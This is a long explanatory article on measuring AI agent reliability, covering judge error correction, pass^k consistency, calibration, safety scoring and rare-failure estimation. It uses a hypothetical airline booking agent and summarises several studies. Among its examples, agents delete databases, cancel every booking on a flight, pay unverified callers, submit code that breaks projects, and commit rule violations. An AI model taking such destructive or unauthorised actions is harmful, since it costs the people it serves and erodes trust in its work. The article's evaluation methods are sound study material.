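| Total | 640 | 7,360 | 8,000 |

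About 60% of the judge's flags are false. The judge rarely flags a sound conversation, but sound conversations far outnumber misleading ones. It agrees with people on 94.6% of conversations, which is worse than the 96.25% it would get by flagging nothing. The flags are still useful, because a clerk who reads the 640 flagged conversations finds 255 misleading ones, compared with about 24 in 640 chosen at random.

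### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare, because it then depends on a small difference between the share of conversations the judge flags and its false-positive rate. In this example, the true failure rate is zero if the judge's specificity is 92%, and 7.2% if it is 98%. An estimate of specificity based on 100 sound conversations can easily be off by three points. With 1,000, the uncertainty in specificity alone still leaves a range of about 2% to 5% for the true failure rate. Sensitivity matters much less here, as lowering it from 85% to 75% raises the estimated failure rate only to 4.3%.

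With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the correction divides by their sum minus 1. For a judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, that divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

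An evaluator should therefore report a range with the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a way to calculate one. Its judge correctly classified 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. The researchers recalculated the rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the data and new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and used the spread of the results as the range.

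The choice of conversations to label can also distort the estimate. Suppose the airline labels 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations and finds 40 misleading ones in the first group and one in the second. In this sample, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 62%, so the formula gives an impossible "true rate" of −50%. This happens because flagged conversations make up half the sample but only 8% of all conversations. Instead of using the formula, the airline should weight each group's misleading rate by that group's share of all conversations, which gives 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 1%, or about 4.1%.

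A judge whose error rates differ between agents is harder to detect. Suppose two agents each mislead passengers in 3.75% of conversations, but the second writes longer messages and the judge's specificity for it is only 92%. The judge flags 10.9% of the second agent's conversations. If the airline corrects this figure using the specificity measured on the first agent, it gets an estimate of 7.4% and wrongly concludes that the second agent misleads passengers about twice as often as the first. Such differences are plausible, since in Korea's runs the judge agreed with people on 98.5% of criteria for one agent and 91.9% for another. The airline should therefore have people label a sample of conversations from each agent it compares, and a new sample whenever it changes the judge.

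The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct, so people should make them independently. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. In the recommender study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this draws people towards the verdict, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

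### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR has compared automatic grading of code with expert judgement. Unit tests can show that code works, but a software project also needs code that people can read and change later. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of tasks. METR's staff then reviewed some of the code for problems such as missing documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

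METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study with actual maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by five AI models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

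METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI code by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. This is a special case of the correction formula, with the maintainers as the judge and good code as what they have to detect. Their sensitivity is 68%, and METR in effect assumes a specificity of 100%, meaning that they never accept bad code. If they accepted 5% of bad code, the corrected rate would be 46%, and METR's adjustment would slightly overstate the agents' performance.

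After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, their acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

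This is strong evidence that a test score overstates how much of an agent's code a project would accept as submitted. It is weaker evidence of what an agent could achieve with help. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism as human developers usually do, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between test scores and acceptance may be different today. METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these largely disappeared when it included only models that had been the best available at their release.

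Accepted changes can also need fixes later. Barnett followed 6,774 accepted changes by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, so if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Code quality may not explain the whole difference, because people and agents may have worked on different kinds of problems. The agent that made the original change also made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes. This reduces the work for people, but faulty code still stays in the project until it is fixed.

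### Research graded by people who had done it

A research result is difficult to grade because few people know the question well enough. Conference reviewers could grade it, but they often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that a conference accepts.

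Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

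Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation on graphics chips, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

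The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low with such specific criticisms. A second run on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, repeated most of the mistakes. The small sample is a bigger limitation than bias, because two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, but they will need more experts because each review took days.

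AI reviewers would be much cheaper than human graders, and the agents had access to several. Their reviews included many of the same criticisms, but listed the most damaging ones among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The AI reviewers also scored more leniently. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

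The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and was right each time, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. To test whether the agents' reviewer can recognise good research, an evaluator would also have to give it papers that experts had accepted.

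## Repeated runs, changed conditions and stated confidence

Suppose, for illustration, that the airline has repaired its tasks, checked its graders and measured the booking agent's accuracy at 90%. Three very different agents could get that score.

| Agent | Chance of success | Accuracy | Succeeds in all five runs | Succeeds at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 90% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
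| B | 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| C | 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent's pass^5 is the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all five runs. For agent A this is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. For agent B it is the average of 1 for the easy tasks and 0.8⁵, or 0.33, for the hard ones.

Agent C is the easiest to manage. If it always fails on bookings that include an infant, the airline can send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. Agent A's errors can occur on any booking, so the clerk would have to check every booking. But agent C would fail a passenger with an infant however often she tried, while agent A would probably get her request right on the second attempt.

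### All of k runs, or one of k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, as a counterpart to pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Researchers had used pass@k for code generation, where it makes sense because a programmer can have an agent write five versions of a function, run the unit tests and keep a version that passes. The booking agent's failed attempts can do more harm, because the first one may already have paid the wrong person. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but succeeded in all eight runs on only about 25% of them.

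To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. For one task,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages over all tasks. If the booking agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 56 ways to choose three runs, and 20 of them contain only successes. Its pass^3 on that task is 20/56, or 0.36. Its pass@3 is 1, because any three runs include at least one success.

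Cubing the success rate of 6/8 is simpler and gives 0.42, but estimates made this way are too high on average. The observed rate varies around the true rate, and raising it to a power enlarges errors above the true rate more than errors below it.

An evaluator needs further assumptions to read pass^k as the probability that the next k attempts will all succeed. According to *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, the attempts must be independent and identically distributed, with the task and the agent's configuration fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier attempts must also leave outside systems unchanged for later ones. If the booking agent refunds a bag fee in its first run and nobody restores the database, the second run has nothing left to refund. Runs can also share a slow server, so five runs in one hour may resemble each other more than five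 spread over a week.

With few tasks, pass^k is also very imprecise. In one of *Bank-World*'s settings, a Gemini model passed all eight attempts on only one of 25 tasks, for a pass^8 of 4%. One more such task would have doubled that score, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

### Equal scores in practice

Agents A and C have close counterparts among current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing hotel bookings and refunding orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had almost the same average score.

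| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once but few of them reliably. On most tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time. An evaluator who ran each task once would have rated the two models equal. GPT-6 Astra would be a much better choice for unattended refunds, provided the airline could identify the tasks that the model never solves.

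Li and colleagues used the shortcut to calculate their published pass^20 figures, because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. The choice of formula matters most for erratic agents. Kimi-K3, for example, has a published pass^20 of 17.6% but solved only 13.4% of the tasks in all 20 runs.

Some of the variation may have come from the simulated customers, whose wording changed from run to run. Li and colleagues had two models audit 19,390 customer replies from a sample of archived runs, and the models flagged 6.3% for claims that neither the customer's brief nor the conversation supported. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked, so the true rate is probably lower. The consistency figures therefore describe an agent together with its simulated customers.

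Consistency on one kind of work is a poor guide to consistency on another. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in 44% of single runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent, succeeding in all eight runs on 18% of tasks and at least once on 64%, compared with 13% and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. On Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, solving 231 tasks in all 20 runs compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 82. Different scaffolds or settings may explain part of the reversal, but the airline still has to repeat runs of its own tasks.

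Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the auditing tasks, but its score also fell, from 69% for success in a single run to 44% for success in all eight runs.

### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

Some of the variation comes from the model, which normally picks each word partly at random. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how much removing this randomness helps. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A strong agent running GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, and in all ten runs on about 36%.

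Three smaller models ran at temperature zero, on software that gives the same output however many other requests the server is handling. With these settings, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 13% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third. For each model, this share was still lower than its average success rate, whereas the two would be equal for a fully repeatable agent. The gap remained presumably because the desktop behaved slightly differently each time.

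Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. They took the missing details from the grading scripts, so some of the gain may come from telling the agents what the grader would check. But the result suggests that some apparently erratic behaviour comes from an agent guessing differently each time at what an ambiguous request means. If a passenger asks for "the early flight" and there are two, the booking agent can become more reliable by asking which one she means.

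Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compare versions of an agent task by task. McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose status changed. If b tasks became reliable, meaning that the agent now solves them in every run, and c tasks stopped being reliable, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose a new prompt makes 22 of the airline's tasks reliable and eight others unreliable. The statistic is the square of the difference divided by the total, 14²/30, or about 6.5. If the prompt made no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, so the airline has good reason to prefer the new prompt. It should still read the eight tasks that got worse, since one of them may be the identity check.

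### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a run under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures, from what engineers require of aircraft, nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
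| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest had errors.

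Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. Agents A, B and C from the start of this section would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1. With only five runs per task, the measure comes out somewhat too high, because chance alone makes some runs agree. A task on which the agent succeeds exactly half the time averages 0.2 instead of 0. The published formula also corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint, so scores quoted from that version may differ.

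The action measures compare the trajectories of pairs of runs. Suppose the booking agent makes the same five calls in two runs but reads the fare rules before the flight search in one and after it in the other. The mix of actions is identical and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of five steps, so the order scores 0.6. Either order is fine for the booking agent, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users can leave out the order measure where order doesn't matter. An auditor who has to follow how the agent reached each refund may want to include it. Resource consistency falls as the cost, time or number of calls varies more between runs.

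### Rewording, new formats and broken tools

Robustness is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the requests lowers the booking agent's accuracy from 90% to 72%, its robustness is 0.8.

GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and missing words. On τ-bench, the researchers also told the simulated customer to keep that style for the rest of the conversation. To test changed formats, they renamed data fields and rewrote times and dates, for example changing "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

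In the test of tool faults, the agents' tool calls went through software that triggered a fault with a probability of 0.2. The most common faults were timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests. But the agents probably saw fewer errors than that. The paper describes retries by the agent, while in its published pseudocode the software itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the experiments followed that code, an error reached the agent on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The agent would then see at least one error in about 27% of runs with 15 calls, compared with 96% if every fault reached it.

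Most models scored close to the maximum when tools had faults or formats changed. Their scores differed much more when the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a bigger problem than a typing error. The contrast may be partly because the fault test was mild.

Rewording also hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that a customer-service request leaves only a few sensible tool calls, so a slight misreading has limited effect, while on an open question it can lead the agent to a different web search and throw off every later step. This is encouraging for the booking agent, but the airline can easily check whether it holds by rewriting its tasks in the style of real passenger messages.

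### Stated confidence

At the end of each run, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Other methods estimate confidence using a second model or the internal probabilities of the agent's model, but a second model adds cost and delay, and most companies that buy access to a model can't see its internal probabilities.

Calibration is the agreement between this stated confidence and the actual rate of success. The evaluator sorts the runs into groups with similar confidence and calculates

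calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of runs in group b, N is the total number of runs, and the other two terms are the group's actual success rate and average stated confidence. An agent that succeeds in 80% of the runs it rates at 80%, and so on for every other level, scores 1.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The evaluator pairs every successful run with every failed one:

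discrimination = pairs in which the success has the higher confidence / all pairs.

Ties usually count as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5. The Brier score, which combines both properties, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

In this illustrative comparison, two agents each handle 200 refunds and get 180 right.

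| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% on all 200 | 100% on 150, 60% on 50 |
| Correct refunds | 180 of 200 | All 150, and 30 of the 50 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but only agent E's confidence helps the clerk choose which refunds to review. If she reviews the 50 that agent E rated at 60%, she will see all 20 of its wrong refunds. She can only choose agent D's refunds at random, so a review of 50 will include about five wrong ones.

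Discrimination is useful even without calibration. If agent E stated 99% and 95% instead of 100% and 60%, it would be badly overconfident about the second group, but the clerk could still tell which refunds to review from the lower figure. The airline needs calibration when it uses the number itself, as in the rule for when the agent should ask the clerk. An agent that states a 1% chance of error on a refund when the true chance is 40% will ask too rarely.

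### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately, with this formula:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs).

A run with one or more violations gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and deletes a database in 1% of its runs. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including safety as a fourth dimension in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.80 to 0.85, despite the deletions. The researchers therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

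This is the right decision, but the safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99, the same as the agent that deletes databases. The airline would tolerate the first agent and switch off the second, so it needs frequency and severity reported separately. Measuring how often the worst violations happen requires much larger samples.

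### Small gains over 24 months

The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability also changed at different rates.

Outcome consistency remained low, even in the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely on GAIA. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

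Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Part of the earlier overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark. Some tasks in the full τ-bench set had wrong answer keys, so an agent could fail even when it was rightly sure of its answer. Calibration improved when the researchers removed those tasks.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying which tasks they would fail.

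Even on τ-bench, the improvement started from a low level. In the detailed results, the models were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, modestly. For most models, setting aside the least confident runs raised accuracy no more than setting aside runs at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. With most of these models, an airline that sent the clerk only the refunds its agent reported low confidence in would gain little over sending refunds at random.

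Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity by the researchers' measure.

### Problems with the measures

An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because its success rate p is 0 on every task. If it also states a confidence of zero each time, it gets a perfect Brier score. Its robustness and discrimination are undefined because it has no successes to compare. Consistency scores can also mislead in less obvious cases. If an agent's success rate on a hard task improves from 10% to 50%, the agent becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task drops from 0.64 to 0.

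Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. But smaller models also fail more tasks every time, which raises their consistency score. The researchers give repeated failure as the likely reason some models look more consistent on harder questions.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate instead. With five runs, this gives agents A, B and C scores of 0.66, 0.74 and 1. The ratio is the chance that an agent that has just solved a task would solve it again in each of four more runs. An agent that always fails gets no score, which is an improvement, but one that dependably solves one task and fails all the others still gets 1. Counts of the tasks that an agent always, sometimes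 and never solves are harder to misread than either measure.

The overall reliability score isn't fully separate from accuracy either. If an agent always gives its true average success rate as its confidence, its Brier score is 0.91 when that rate is 90% and 0.75 when it is 50%. In both cases, the stated confidence doesn't help predict which tasks the agent will fail. A model's predictability score can therefore rise just because its accuracy does.

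The evidence is also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using two benchmarks, one scaffold for each and a temperature of zero. The benchmarks cover only question answering and airline service, and 26 tasks are few for comparing 15 models. A scaffold that retries failed calls or checks its own work could change the results, and the temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are at normal settings. The researchers plan to test widely used coding agents next.

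The safety results have the weakest support because they rest on the judgements of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and people did not validate those judgements. The researchers' scoring formula also makes violations look milder. Their prompt told GPT-4o to rate severity from 0 to 10 and described 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and counts ratings that the prompt calls "medium" as low. The formula doesn't affect how many violations GPT-4o found, so the decline in their number is better supported than the finding that most were mild.

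### Whether more capable agents would make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable is enough to make them reliable only at the limit of perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. An agent that never fails is also consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Harder benchmarks will probably keep models below that limit. Until they reach it, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as agents A and C do. An agent that scores well on a benchmark's own wording can also do much worse when users phrase things differently.

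GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are current examples of this difference. The objection still has some merit, because higher accuracy leaves less room for agents to differ. At a given accuracy, pass^5 is lowest when an agent has the same chance of success on every task, and highest when it either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
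|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

At 99% accuracy, consistency over five runs is hardly a concern, but an airline handles many more refunds than that. If an agent has a 99% chance of success on each of 100 similar refunds, its chance of completing all of them without an error is only 37%. Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the remaining errors are.

The study's own results support the objection more strongly for structured work. On τ-bench, reliability rose moderately along with capability, while on GAIA the link was weak. The booking agent's work is much closer to τ-bench than to GAIA, so the airline can expect a better model to be somewhat more reliable as well. It should measure the improvement before it removes the clerk.

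### What a claim of reliability has to state

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because researchers disagree about what counts as a failure and nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent will encounter. They offer their twelve measures as a working substitute.

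Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep more of the traditional approach. They accept a reliability claim only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The conditions would be hard to describe for an agent that browses the whole web, but the airline knows which requests, languages and tools its booking agent has to handle. It could claim, for example, that the agent completed 85% of 200 refund tasks correctly in all five runs, with requests in English and working payment tools. It would also state that it counted paying an unverified caller as a failure, even if the money reached the right person.

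Pan and colleagues would also count a handover to a person as reliable behaviour when the agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. A grader that only compares databases would fail that run because the refund is missing. The airline should therefore decide before the test which handovers count as successes, or the agent will score better by guessing. The airline also has to repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool, because the old results came from a different agent.

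## Estimating rare and severe failures

Suppose the booking agent has two faults. In 2% of requests, it gets a refund wrong, at an average loss of €30. Once in 100,000 requests, when a passenger asks to cancel her booking, it cancels every booking on the flight, which costs the airline €60,000. A test of 10,000 runs would turn up about 200 wrong refunds but have a 90% chance of showing no cases of the second fault. The agent would score about 98% with or without that fault.

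### Expected harm and a separate limit

Expected harm is probability × severity, added up over every kind of failure:

expected harm per request = Σ (probability × loss).

Each fault costs an average of €0.60 per request, or €600 a day at 1,000 requests. The wrong refunds cost about the same every day, so the airline can allow for them in its prices. The other fault costs nothing for months, then strands a planeload of passengers and costs €60,000 in an afternoon.

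Expected harm helps the airline decide what to repair first, but it shouldn't be the only condition for letting the agent work. Suppose a new version gets only 0.5% of refunds wrong but cancels flights one and a half times as often. Expected harm falls from €1.20 to €1.05 per request, even though the more severe failure is now more likely. The total also depends on how often the agent cancels flights, which nobody has measured. If it really cancels one in every 10,000 requests, the original version's expected harm is €6.60, not €1.20. Like the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues, expected harm also combines frequency and severity in one number. The airline should therefore set a limit on severe failures that applies however much other harm falls.

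The airline can derive the limit from the risk it will accept over a year. At 1,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means three or four cancelled flights a year. To keep the chance of even one in a year below 10%, the airline needs a failure rate below about 1 in 3.5 million.

### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

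(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Failures that the limit still allows at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 10.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in about ten years |

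The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But an agent that fails in 0.5% of runs has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If the evaluator repairs the fault after a failure, the count of runs restarts from zero.

Published safety results don't always come with such a limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 930. The paper also quotes a share of 0.0% from the system card of GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

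The rule of three counts every run as independent evidence, which often makes the upper limit on the failure rate too low. Suppose 300 runs with no failures consist of 30 tasks run ten times each, and each task either always triggers the fault or never does. The evaluator has then tested only 30 cases, so the upper limit is 10%, not 1%. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 independent runs with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%.

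The most important assumption is that the test tasks resemble real use. Suppose the agent cancels whole flights only when someone leaves a group booking. Such requests make up 1 in 1,000 real requests, and the agent mishandles half of them, so the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If the test contains no group bookings, 30,000 runs without a failure will put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, and another million runs of the same tasks won't correct that error.

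The airline can separately test situations it suspects are risky. If it completes 300 runs with group bookings without a failure, the limit on the failure rate for those requests is 1%. Group bookings make up 1 in 1,000 requests, so they can add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. Establishing the same limit with ordinary requests would take 300,000 runs. But this works only if the airline has thought of the situation and knows how common it is.

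Even with the right tasks, running each one only a few times can miss dangerous behavior. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate test. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

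Some of that rise may come from errors by the model judge that labelled the responses, which agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses would flag 14% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 attempts, close to the 16% of previously clean prompts that failed in the longer test. But with another model, Gemma 3n E4B, only 3.8% of clean prompts failed later, so false flags probably don't explain most of the increase.

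### Importance sampling

An upper limit may be enough to reject an agent, but comparing two agents that both look safe requires estimating each one's failure rate. If an evaluator simply counts failures over n runs with a true failure rate of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million runs, which would cost €4 million at the booking agent's €0.40 per run.

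Importance sampling collects failures from an altered version of the model that fails more often, called the proposal, and then corrects for the alteration:

1. The evaluator defines the failure so that a grader can recognise it in any output.
2. She builds the proposal, for example by retraining the model slightly towards the failure.
3. She runs the proposal N times and picks out the failures.
4. For each failure, she calculates how likely the original model was to write exactly that output, and divides this by the proposal's probability of writing it. The ratio is the failure's weight.
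5. She adds up the weights and divides the sum by N.

In symbols,

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ p(y)/q(y),

where the sum covers the failed outputs y, p is the original model's probability and q is the proposal's. Both are computable because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output.

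Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and runs sampled from the proposal fail 1% of the time. In the ideal case, the proposal makes every possible failure exactly 1,000 times more likely. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator sees about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives 1 in 100,000. The relative error is again about 10%, with a thousandth as many runs.

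Real proposals don't amplify every failure equally. Suppose the agent can cancel a whole flight by leaving the passenger's name blank or by entering the flight number as the booking code. Each mistake has a probability of 5 in a million, but the proposal leaves the name blank in 1% of runs and enters the wrong code in only 1 in a million.

A typical test of 10,000 runs then contains about 100 blank names and no wrong codes. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is half the true rate. In about one test in 100, a wrong code appears with a weight of 5, which raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average across many tests, but hardly any single test gives the true rate. An evaluator who runs one test will probably see about 100 failures with identical weights and conclude that the estimate is precise.

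Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the problem in a formula:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and D measures how unevenly it amplifies the failures. In the ideal case D is 0, and 10,000 runs give an error of 10%. In the example with the wrong codes, D is about 2,500 and the error is 500%.

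One remedy is to combine several proposals, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) does. Each failure's weight is then based on its average probability under the proposals. If half the runs come from a proposal that favours blank names and half from one that favours wrong codes, every failure has a weight of about 1/1,000 and the estimate is sound again. The evaluator still has to know about both mistakes to choose these proposals.

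### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

Importance sampling of this kind estimates the failure rate for a given request. A deployed agent will receive many requests that the test didn't include, and some may be more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst of those requests will be.

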